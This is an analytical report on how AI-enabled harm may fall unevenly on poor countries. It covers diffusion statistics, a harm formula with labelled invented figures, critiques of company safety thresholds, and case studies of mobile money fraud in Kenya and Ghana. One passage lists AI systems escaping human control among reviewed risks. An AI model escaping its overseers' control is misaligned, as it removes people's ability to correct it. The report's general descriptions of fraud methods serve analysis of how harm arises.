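# Where Harm from AI Will Fall: Evidence from Poor and Conflict-Affected Countries

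## What decides where a technology does harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people when someone misuses it, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice. It can also do harm by failing in ordinary use, as when a clinic's software suggests the wrong drug. Most evidence on both kinds of harm comes from high-income, English-speaking settings, according to a panel of forty experts in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These places have steady electricity, working courts and banks that sometimes refund stolen money, so evidence from them may be a poor guide to where AI will do the most damage.

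The same fraud can do more harm in a poor country than in a rich one, even when less money is at stake. Suppose a caller with a cloned voice persuades an office worker in a rich country that her brother is in jail and needs money. Her bank holds the transfer for a day, she reaches her brother, and she cancels it. The caller then tricks a market trader in a poor country, who keeps her working capital in an account on her phone, into sending a small fraction of the amount the office worker nearly lost. The transfer is instant, the police take no report, and she cannot restock her stall.

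### Diffusion, exposure and protective capacity

Diffusion is the spread of a technology between and within countries. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) describes innovations crossing borders through trade and shared knowledge and then spreading through an economy, and distinguishes this process from any productivity gains that follow. Diffusion can be measured by arrival, meaning when a technology first appears or how many people have tried it, or by intensity, meaning how much they use it. If every teacher in a town has opened a chatbot once, arrival is high but intensity is low. Intensity can be high where few people use the technology, as when ten clerks run a town's whole tax office on a chatbot.

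The best-known figures on AI use measure how many people it has reached. Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the estimate counts anyone who visited one of 19 tools during the period, so a single visit is treated the same as daily use. Microsoft directly observes visits mainly on Windows desktops and tablets and scales up from there, so the estimate depends mostly on scaling where most people go online by phone. Where there is too little data even for that, Microsoft uses the regional average. Our World in Data notes that this is why several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Missing data also limited Andersson Lipcsey's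 study of sixteen developing countries, which includes no low-income country because the datasets did not overlap for any.

Measured AI use can depend more on definitions than on how many people actually use AI. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares two figures for Kenya. In one report, 97.5% of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. Another major report gave 8.7%. Excluding people who are offline raises the percentage, but it cannot explain a gap that large by itself. If the second figure covers all adults and both reports define "use" the same way, fewer than one in ten Kenyan adults would be online, and the actual share is far higher.

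Exposure is the number of people or systems that an AI-enabled harm could reach in a place, whether or not those people use AI themselves. It can therefore be high where few people use AI. A deepfake (a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person) requires only a photograph of its victim. The United Nations panel reports that the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography are women, and that such attacks can drive women, especially journalists, out of public life. A police camera can match a man's face to the wrong name even if he has never owned a phone. A whole district can lose its water if attackers use AI to break into the utility's computers.

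The panel describes AI as changing an economy in steps, from the technology to access, then adoption in daily work, then diffusion across firms and regions, and finally economic results. A country has to complete all of these steps to grow richer from AI, but people can be harmed by other people's use of AI without having access to it themselves.

Protective capacity is whatever prevents, limits or repairs harm in a place, including technical defences, courts, regulators, health care, insurance and a free press. Some of it comes from foreign developers, who train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But the United Nations panel notes that models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages, those with little machine-readable text, than in English. Many governments have no say in fixing this. The panel cites a United Nations trade agency's count of 118 countries, most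 of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

Harm from a system can involve three places: the place of building, where a company makes the system; the place of operation, where the people running it are; and the place of harm, where the people it hurts live. A gang in one country can use a model built in a second to rob people in a third. The police who could arrest the gang then answer to a different government from the victims' own, and the company that could close the gang's account answers to neither government.

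### How unevenly AI has spread

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to Microsoft estimates reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North (the rich industrial countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3%, and Thailand's was 13.4%. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%, according to a Chinese report on the same estimates, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

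The two groups overlap more than their averages suggest. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter, according to the trade news site IT-Online, while Japan was at 22.5%. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10% in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. It also found lower use in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after allowing for income and internet access.

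Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the gap at 9.8 points in the first half of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was 12.6. The ratio of northern to southern use barely changed over the same period, going from 1.75 to 1.78. Use grew by roughly a quarter in both groups, which added more points in the North because it started higher. The ratio is probably the better measure of whether poor countries are catching up, and it shows them holding their place.

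The same Microsoft report sets AI use beside the things it depends on:

| First quarter of 2026 | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity access | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the last row by the internet row gives a rough estimate of AI use among people who are online, about 31 in 100 in the North and 23 in 100 in the South. Much of the gap in AI use therefore comes from the gap in internet access. The estimate is rough because the two rows cover different age groups and Microsoft uses internet access to build its own estimate of AI use.

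Averages over half the world also hide the countries at the bottom. In a low-infrastructure state, electricity, internet access, public records and public services reach only part of the population. Many of these states are in Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 900 million people are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026). The region has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are fit for AI work.

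Computing power is far more concentrated than AI use. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15% and all other countries together 10%, according to the United Nations panel. The panel also counts 59 notable new models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. These figures are a good measure of where AI is built but almost no use for working out where it will do harm, because a criminal or a militia does not need a data centre. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained network, and the panel rates the developer's power to prevent misuse after that as "almost none".

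Even estimates of how many people use AI worldwide differ widely. The panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, while the World Bank's *Making AI work* reports that over three billion use generative AI every month. A monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one, but hardly enough to triple the total. These data are good enough to show that AI use is much lower in the South than in the North, but too rough to rank poor countries precisely.

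Data on AI in poor countries is limited, which is one reason to look at older technologies that reached those countries first, such as cheap drones and phone payments. These technologies use little or no AI, but they can serve as proxy cases, giving evidence of how AI capability may spread and who may get it. Because copying software costs less than shipping hardware, a proxy may understate how fast AI arrives.

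### A formula for harm

A simple product shows how these pieces fit together:

**harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success × share never recovered**

The number of attempts depends mostly on how widely the technology has spread among attackers and how exposed victims are. Protective capacity affects how often attempts succeed, through defences, and the share of losses that victims never recover, through refunds, courts and insurance. The following figures are invented and cover a year of fraud per 100,000 people in a rich country A and a poor country B.

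| Invented figures, per 100,000 people | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 4% |
| Successful frauds | 10 | 20 |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $80 |
| Share never recovered | 40% | 95% |
| **Harm in dollars** | **$8,000** | **$1,520** |
| Daily income per person | $100 | $5 |
| **Harm in days of income** | **80** | **304** |

Both rows cover the same frauds, measured in different units. Country A suffers more than five times as much harm as country B in dollars, but country B suffers almost four times as much as country A in days of income.

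A bank deciding where to spend its security budget, or a detective tracing the money, has good reason to count losses in dollars. Days of income are a better measure of how badly people are hurt, because a dollar matters more to someone who has few. They are still a crude measure because they don't account for savings, which can keep a family from going hungry after it loses sixteen days' income.

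The reversal depends on the figures assumed for country B. If B's defences were as good as A's, so that only 1% of attempts succeeded, its harm would fall to 76 days of income, below A's 80, and the ranking would no longer depend on the unit. Giving B A's 60% recovery rate instead would reduce its harm only to 128 days, still well above A's. The reversal also disappears if B's daily income is above $19. This invented example shows that the choice of measure can reverse the order of two countries, but not that it usually will, and ranking real countries requires real data.

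The formula treats its four factors as separate, but attackers' choices link them. An attempt in country A brings in $20 on average before any recovery, and one in country B brings in $3.20. If each attempt costs the gang $5 in wages and phone time, attempts in B lose money, so the gang leaves B alone. If software that translates, writes and speaks cuts the cost to $1, attempts in B become profitable. Lower costs may therefore matter most in places that were previously too poor to be worth targeting.

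AI's contribution to a harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without AI. Suppose that gangs working by hand would have made only 250 of the 500 attempts in country B. The harm would then have been $760 instead of $1,520, so AI's contribution is $760. If the gangs would have made all 500 attempts anyway, with the same success, AI's contribution is zero, even if a machine placed every call. Counting all incidents involving AI therefore overstates its contribution.

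For accidents, "attempts" means the number of times people rely on a system, and "success" means a harmful error. For injuries and deaths, the loss is measured in years of health or life, and the share never recovered is 100% for a death. The formula is weakest on rare disasters, because an average over a thousand quiet years and one terrible year doesn't describe either kind of year.

### Two opposite effects of poor infrastructure

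Missing infrastructure can prevent harm. Hackers cannot black out a town with no power grid, and a cloned voice cannot reach a woman who has no phone. In a measured example, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries.

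Missing infrastructure can also make a harm worse, because nothing stops it and nobody repairs it. Andersson Lipcsey expected rapid diffusion to hurt workers in poorer countries more, partly because their governments have far less money for retraining or job guarantees. This is compatible with the World Bank's figures, because fewer people lose their jobs in poorer countries but each loss may do more damage. With a third of the exposure, poorer countries would still suffer less harm overall unless each loss did about three times as much damage as in richer ones.

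The blocking effect may not last, because AI no longer needs a laptop and a fast connection to reach people. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These tools can bring a farmer a forecast or a nurse a second opinion, but fraudsters can use the same channels. Protective capacity tends to come later, because a phone company can put up a mast much faster than a state can build a court that poor people can use. If country B's new connections double the attempts to 1,000 and nothing else changes, its harm doubles to 608 days of income. To bring harm back to its earlier level, the country would have to cut the success rate from 4% to 2%, or raise the share of money recovered from 5% to more than half.

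## What the main AI risk analyses assume

Much of what governments and companies know about harm from AI comes from the scientific review that governments commission for their AI summits, the United Nations panel's report, and the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take. Critics in Africa argue that these documents assume a country has working courts and a free press, and so miss much of the harm that AI does elsewhere. They are partly right, but their criticism fits the company frameworks much better than the other two documents, and some of it rests on claims that nobody has measured.

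### What each document counts

The summit review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), covers eight risks from general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. Four involve deliberate misuse: crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions, where systems are unreliable or escape human control. The other two are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and leaves the broader subjects to bodies such as the United Nations panel.

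The review sets no threshold for how bad a harm must be, because its purpose is to summarise evidence without recommending policy. On poorer countries, it gives a general warning that risks may take different forms where infrastructure and institutions differ. It is more specific about language and culture, citing a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia. It adds that the standard tests of AI are heavily skewed towards English, which makes weaknesses in other languages harder to find. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated advisers to the review, but none of its writers lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

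The United Nations panel has eight members from African countries and a much wider subject that covers human rights, children's safety and the environment. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars either. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons. The summit review does not include armed conflict among its eight risks, so neither document has a chapter on what AI might do in a war such as Sudan's.

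The panel says the most about poorer countries. It finds that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because local resilience and the capacity to limit damage are weak, and that safeguards work less well in low-resource languages. It also warns that most evidence comes from high-income, English-language settings. This matters because findings do not transfer well even between rich countries. Young American workers in jobs exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect, so the American result is a poor guide to countries like Malawi.

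Company frameworks are much narrower. Each lists the dangerous abilities that a company will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gave its closest attention only to risks that were also new and whose damage would be either immediate or beyond repair. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave almost the same figures as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

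The companies assess whether a model could plausibly help someone cause thousands of deaths, so that they can act before that happens. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The companies also choose their own thresholds. In July 2026 the United Nations panel noted that nobody outside the companies verified these thresholds and that no standard tests existed. This has begun to change. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic described giving staff of the nonprofit METR access like that of its own employees. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR. All four come from the United States or Britain, so the new arrangements add little evidence from poorer countries.

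### What a threshold in dollars leaves out

A threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars applies to every country, but only large economies can lose that much. Malawi produces roughly $12 billion a year, so a disaster could destroy a whole year's output there and still fall far below the threshold. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is about two-thirds of 1% of annual US output. The same share of Malawi's output is about $80 million.

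A threshold in deaths does not have this problem, because a death in Malawi counts the same as a death in Ohio. OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two, so a disaster that killed thousands of Malawians would qualify. The definition misses heavy losses without mass death, such as a region losing its savings or access to credit. It could also miss deaths that happen one at a time in thousands of clinics, because nobody may ever trace them to the same model.

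Read literally, OpenAI's requirement that damage be immediate or beyond repair would treat the same fraud as more serious in a country with little protective capacity. An $80 loss is easy to repair where a bank refunds it, and may be impossible to repair where nobody does. In practice the fraud would be excluded anyway, because it would fail the test of size.

### Orembo's argument about institutions

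Model risk is danger from what a model can do, and deployment risk is danger from how people use a system in a particular setting. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that international safety work concentrates on model risks such as deception and help with weapons, while many of the harms that Africans experience come from deployment. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do damage in a new country, because the institutions around it are different. Orembo works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

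Her examples are ordinary. Credit-scoring software shuts informal workers out of loans, and citizens cannot realistically refuse a digital identity scheme. A welfare system makes decisions that nobody can appeal, and a medical translation model fails in a language its makers never tested.

Orembo's main point is that safety rules work by giving other people something to act on. Suppose a company publishes a transparency report admitting that its loan software rejects women more often than men. In a country with strong institutions, a journalist reads the report, a regulator opens an inquiry, and a court orders compensation. Where there is no regulator with staff and no court that the women can afford, the same report changes nothing. Orembo applies this reasoning to voluntary commitments and to risk tiers, the categories by which a law applies stricter rules to more dangerous uses.

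Parts of the summit review fit her description. In their chapter on resilience, Bengio and colleagues suggest unemployment insurance and public–private training partnerships to help workers whose jobs AI changes. Their funding examples include grants from the British government and a programme run by an American defence research agency, and their example of a failed recovery is New York after Hurricane Sandy. A state with little infrastructure could adopt few of these measures soon. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a community's language, location and wealth affect which measures suit it, and that there is little evidence on whether any of them work against AI risks.

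Evidence from medicine also supports her view that institutions determine what a system does. The United Nations panel describes AI that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified.

However, the contrast between rich and poor countries is weaker than Orembo's argument requires. The panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that assurance of a model's safety depends largely on its developer's goodwill. Rich countries may have better courts for fraud victims, but few of their officials can check a frontier model either. Her argument is therefore strongest on everyday harms such as fraud and unfair refusals, which ordinary courts and regulators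 handle.

The line between model risk and deployment risk is also hard to draw. Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, but a model that translates badly into Tigrinya does so wherever anyone uses it. Its developer could fix this for every country at once by training the model on more Tigrinya, whereas local institutions have to make sure that a patient can complain about a wrong prescription. Asking who can fix a problem is more useful for deciding who should act than asking which kind of risk it is.

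### Which claims rest on measurement

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, gives a longer statement of the African case. It organises risks under the three headings of the 2025 summit review, which it calls the gold standard in the field. The subjects it covers at length include bias and environmental damage, which the review dropped a year later.

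They propose an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum under the African Union and test suites in more than 25 African languages. They also call for a human rights policy centred on the most vulnerable people and for wider public education about AI.

The evidence behind the main claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI knows less about poorer countries | Bengio and colleagues | Measured, by asking models about different countries |
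| Few African states work on AI safety | Segun and colleagues | Measured, with a low bar for "work" |
| AI is increasing cybercrime in Africa | Segun and colleagues | Press reports and totals with no separate figure for AI |
| AI-made content worsened ethnic conflict | Segun and colleagues | Mostly press reports and commentary |
| The global South is more vulnerable to misuse | United Nations panel | Asserted |
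| Safety instruments fail without courts, regulators and a press | Orembo | Argued from examples |

The second claim has the clearest numerical evidence. A survey called the Global Index on Responsible AI found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by governments or other organisations, in 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Weak evidence was enough to count, so a stricter test would leave fewer than 11. Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three of the index's categories, and its evidence for a government framework was a passage in a digital plan about the need for a future AI strategy. The index counts policies and projects, so it doesn't measure how much harm AI does in the 30 countries where it found no activity.

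The claims about harm are weaker. Segun and colleagues report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. That is around 15 per person, so the total probably includes automated probes that did nothing. They do not estimate how many involved AI, so the figure does not show how much AI contributed. They also cite an account, which they call anecdotal, of loan software in South Africa rejecting more applications from black women. That is evidence that Orembo's credit-scoring example can happen, but not of how often it does.

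Their claim about Ethiopia shows how an analysis can blame the wrong kind of AI. They write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. That war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people must have written nearly all of the hate speech. One of their sources is a BBC report that Facebook's algorithms had "supercharged" hate speech during the war. The software that decides which posts people see is also AI, and it may well have made the violence worse. Safeguards on chatbots would not have prevented that, because the harm came from which posts Facebook promoted.

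The panel's finding on vulnerability matters most, because other people now build on it. It appears twice in the United Nations report. The first time, the printed reference is to a dataset of cultural stereotypes, which may be a numbering error. The second time, the references are to work on AI colonialism, AI's water use and the supply of minerals. None of the four is about misuse such as fraud or cyberattacks, and the panel does not compare losses or injuries between North and South. The finding is still plausible, for the reasons Orembo gives, but the panel has stated a hypothesis as a result.

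Several of these authors work together or rely on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Yoshua Bengio chairs the summit review and co-chairs the United Nations panel, whose report cites the review. Tegawendé Bissyandé sits on the panel and co-wrote the African agenda paper. Orembo cites the panel as reaching a conclusion similar to hers, and a colleague from her institute helped write the agenda paper.

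### How records skew the map

Many attempts to count harm from AI start with incident databases, which collect reports of things that went wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, most evidence on harm from fake content comes from such databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both draw largely on English-language news, so a case gets in only if a victim tells someone, a journalist writes about it in a language the compilers follow, and somebody notices that AI was involved.

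Differences at each step of reporting multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rich country has 1,000 AI-assisted frauds in a year. If 40% of the victims tell someone, journalists cover 10% of those cases, and 90% of the stories are in English, the database gains 36 entries. In a poor country with 4,000 such frauds, if 10% of the victims tell someone, journalists cover 2% of those cases, and 25% of the stories are in English, the database gains two entries. The poor country has four times as many frauds but one-eighteenth as many entries.

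Researchers cannot correct for this by multiplying every country's total by the same number, because the losses at each step differ from place to place. Even one country's trend can mislead. The OECD's monthly count of incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021, but journalists also became far more interested in AI over those years.

Asking people directly gives a different picture from counting recorded cases. The United Nations panel cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. One figure counts children and the other counts files, so the gap between them does not measure how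 much the records miss. But someone working only from the charity's files would not have guessed that more than a million children were affected.

Harm from AI is underreported in rich countries too. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. They also note that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment. Underreporting happens everywhere, but it distorts comparisons between countries because some report much less than others.

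AI companies also have records of how people use their products. One of the better documented cases in the African agenda paper comes from OpenAI, which banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI could find this activity without help from the Ghanaian press. It can see from its records what the group wrote, but not whether any voter changed their mind. Companies also cannot see how people use open-weight models on other people's computers.

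Official testing has similar gaps. Government safety institutes test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Orembo notes that very few countries in the global South belong to their network. Kenya is a member. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa in 2025, and note that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African researchers to run large automated tests. Systems therefore often arrive before anyone has checked them in local languages or workplaces. Orembo suggests one regional institute under the African Union, since 54 separate ones are not realistic.

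New laws may worsen the imbalance for a while. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. This should give Europe much better records, so readers who compare raw totals may conclude that AI is more dangerous there than in countries that don't require reporting.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophes

People who set thresholds in thousands of deaths have a strong reply to these criticisms, which is that a rare event can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that everyday failures and misuse of AI kill 5,000 people a year in poor countries, and that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 20 million people. That is 20,000 expected deaths a year from the pandemic. More than four-fifths of humanity lives in low- and middle-income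 countries, so at least 16,000 of those expected deaths would be there even if the disease struck everywhere equally. Someone who cared only about poor countries would still have good reason to work on preventing the pandemic first.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed probability of one in a thousand. If the probability is one in ten thousand, the expected toll falls to 2,000, which is lower than the toll from everyday harms. Nobody knows the true probability to within a factor of ten. The United Nations panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the biological risk.

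The reply also makes a strong case for acting through AI companies before they release their models. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and a handful of them build the most capable ones. A safeguard they build into a model before release reaches every country that uses the model, and Malawi pays nothing for it. Improving the courts of a hundred countries would cost more. For open-weight models, there is almost no chance to act after release. Orembo accepts that the concerns about frontier models are legitimate, and she asks that tests include African languages and conditions.

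Not every document has to cover every harm, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed their review partly to complement the panel's. But the two kinds of harm do not get equal follow-up. Companies attach tests, staff and promises to the catastrophic risks in their frameworks. The panel describes the everyday harms but cannot make anyone act on them, and the governments that could do so often have the fewest regulators.

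The claim that one safeguard protects everybody also assumes that the safeguard works in every language. A person anywhere who wants help with a weapon can write to a chatbot in whichever language gets the best answer. Even companies that worry only about catastrophes therefore have a reason to test in low-resource languages. Fraud is different, because criminals can commit it with cheap tools that fall well below any company's threshold. How much their victims lose also depends on local banks, phone companies and police.

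## Mobile money fraud in Kenya and Ghana

Mobile money lets people keep and send money with a phone number instead of a bank account. It spread through Kenya and Ghana years before ChatGPT existed, and fraud followed. This makes it a useful proxy for how people's exposure to harm and the capacity to protect them can grow at different speeds. Fraud on these accounts is common, and victims struggle to get their money back. But most of the methods investigators describe work without AI, and the official figures do not separate out the frauds that used it.

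### How mobile money works and why it spread

To open an account, a customer registers a SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to its number, shows an identity document and chooses a PIN. To put money in, she gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who sends the same sum from the agent's electronic balance to hers. To pay someone, she enters a phone number, an amount and her PIN. The recipient can spend the balance or withdraw it as cash from another agent. This works on a basic phone with no internet connection.

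Mobile money did best where banks were scarce, mainly because of its agents. An agent needs a phone, some cash and an existing shop, while a bank branch needs a building, guards and customers rich enough to pay for both. When the phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA in Kenya in 2007, most Kenyan adults had no bank account, and people who worked in Nairobi often sent money home with a bus driver or a relative.

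*The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi 2026), written for the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reports 2.3 billion registered accounts worldwide in 2025, of which customers used 593 million in a given month. Payments that year came to $2.1 trillion. The industry took 20 years to reach $1 trillion a year and four more to double that. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for two-thirds of the value of payments and more than half of the active accounts. Almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had no other formal account in 2024, so they had no bank balance to fall back on if a fraudster emptied their mobile money account.

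M-PESA is part of daily life in Kenya. It had 41.7 million active customers in the year to March 2026 and handled 46.4 billion transactions, according to Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026). That is about three transactions a day for each customer, averaging roughly 900 Kenyan shillings (Sh), or $7, each. More than a third were tiny payments that Safaricom processes free.

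The best-known evidence that mobile money benefits households comes from *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack. It compared Kenyan households in places where many agents had opened early with households in places where few had, and estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. Critics have objected that the estimate gives too little weight to harms such as debt and failed small businesses. An earlier study by Suri and Jack found that households without M-PESA cut their spending by about 7% after a shock such as an illness, while households that used it kept their spending steady because relatives could send help quickly. A defrauded family can therefore lose its protection against the next emergency as well as its money.

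### From the phone call to the cash

In a common fraud, a market trader gets a text message that looks like a receipt for money received. The fraudster then calls her. He might say that he sent the money by mistake and ask her to return it, or that he works for the phone company and needs her PIN to fix a fault. The fraud usually fails if she checks her actual balance or hangs up and calls the company's official number.

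If the victim pays, the money goes to the account of a money mule, a person who lends or rents out an account and may know little about the fraud. The gang splits the money among several accounts, and somebody withdraws it as cash from an agent. Safaricom can reverse a payment while the money is still in the receiving account, but not after it has been withdrawn.

Kenya's chief prosecutor, Renson Ingonga, has described networks of mules who pass money through many mobile wallets, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Digital Fraud* (2026). In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades the phone company, without talking to the victim, to move her number to a new SIM card. The criminal then receives her calls and security codes. Safaricom investigated 47 such cases in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Safaricom SIM Swap Fraud Investigations Up 327pc* (2025).

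Agents can also be victims of fraud. In July 2026 Kenyan police arrested eight people over a SIM swap that allegedly took more than Sh1.2 million from an M-PESA operator in the northern town of Marsabit. Other agents cheat their customers, most often by charging more than the official fee. For *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, the economist Francis Annan told customers in Ghanaian markets the correct fees and how to report overcharging. Misconduct fell by roughly 70%, and agents' sales rose. Overcharging needs no technology, and Annan's experiment suggests that much of it depends on customers not knowing the official fees.

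### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

Imitating a voice with AI requires a recording, and a fraudster can find hours of speech by a chief executive or a television presenter but often none by a trader's brother. Kenyan warnings fit this pattern. *How Safaricom Is Tackling Cyber Threats to Protect Transactions* (Wakoba, 2026) describes AI-generated videos of trusted executives and false promises to double a customer's limit on Fuliza, M-PESA's overdraft. *How to Avoid Fuliza Deepfake Scams* (Musoba, 2026) warned customers about the same trick less than two weeks later. Both articles are warnings, so they show that the method exists but not how many people lost money to it.

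AI's language ability helps fraudsters less in Ghana than in Ireland or the United States. Models usually work worse in low-resource languages such as Twi, which millions of Ghanaians speak, and local fraudsters already speak Twi fluently.

AI can also let gangs attempt more frauds, since one person with a chatbot can hold many conversations at once. This saves less on wages in Kenya, where gangs can hire callers cheaply, than in countries where wages are high. More calls also don't bring in proportionately more money if a gang runs short of mule accounts to receive it. If a gang has ten accounts and Safaricom blocks each after it has received Sh50,000, the gang can collect at most Sh500,000, however many calls it makes.

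Safaricom named social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people into giving up information or approving payments, as the leading fraud threat to its customers in the year to March 2026. The largest contributor was social engineering in person (Wakoba, 2026, *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases*), for which a cloned voice is of little use.

### What the Bank of Ghana counts

Ghana has a fuller official count of fraud than Kenya. Its central bank, the Bank of Ghana, collects fraud reports from banks, smaller deposit-takers and payment service providers, including the companies that run mobile wallets. It totals the cases and the value at risk, which is all the money the frauds put in danger, including sums the institutions later saved.

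| Bank of Ghana fraud reports | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, all institutions | 16,733 | 24,778 |
| Value at risk, all institutions | GH¢99m | GH¢101m |
| Banks and deposit-takers | GH¢79.7m | GH¢64.5m |
| Payment service providers | about GH¢19m | GH¢37m |

The totals come from Graphic Online's *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%*, and the bank figures come from the Ghana Association of Banks' *Insights*. The 2024 figure for payment providers is the total minus the bank figure. SBM Intelligence's *Digital money means digital theft* reports that more than 97% of the 2025 cases occurred at payment providers. It describes the total of about GH¢100 million as a loss, but that figure is an upper limit because some of the money was never stolen.

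Payment providers had about 24,000 fraud cases, averaging around GH¢1,540 each. Banks and deposit-takers had fewer than 750, but these averaged at least GH¢86,000 and made up almost two-thirds of the total value. The Ghana Association of Banks notes that cash theft accounts for much of the banks' share. A regulator would therefore look first at bank staff with access to cash if it ranked problems by value, but at phones if it ranked them by number of victims.

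The smaller average loss, GH¢1,540, can still be a disaster. It equals about two weeks of average income per person in Ghana in 2025, or 77 days' pay at the legal minimum wage of just under GH¢20 a day. A few large frauds may pull up the average loss, so the typical victim probably loses less.

Victims and institutions often fail to get the money back. According to MyJoyOnline, the Bank of Ghana's report for 2024 described recovery as a significant challenge because court cases last so long that institutions give up. A trader who has lost GH¢1,540 has much less reason to pursue a case than a bank with lawyers.

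### Why the Kenyan figures disagree

Kenyan sources differ widely on how much fraud involves mobile money. *Kenya: Mobile Money Features in Half of Reported Fraud Cases* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the government's cybercrime committee reviewed 102 reported cases of computer fraud from February to July 2026, and that mobile money was the payment method or destination in 51 of them. The committee classed only 19 cases, or 18.6% of the total, as mobile money fraud, because many of the others were investment or cryptocurrency schemes that used a phone wallet to collect the money. *New Financial Scams Sweep Kenya as Authorities Watch* (Diarra, 2026) puts mobile money fraud at 58% of reported cybercrime in the first half of the year. The committee's 18.6% is the better guide to fraud on mobile accounts themselves, though the 51 cases better show how often criminals rely on those accounts.

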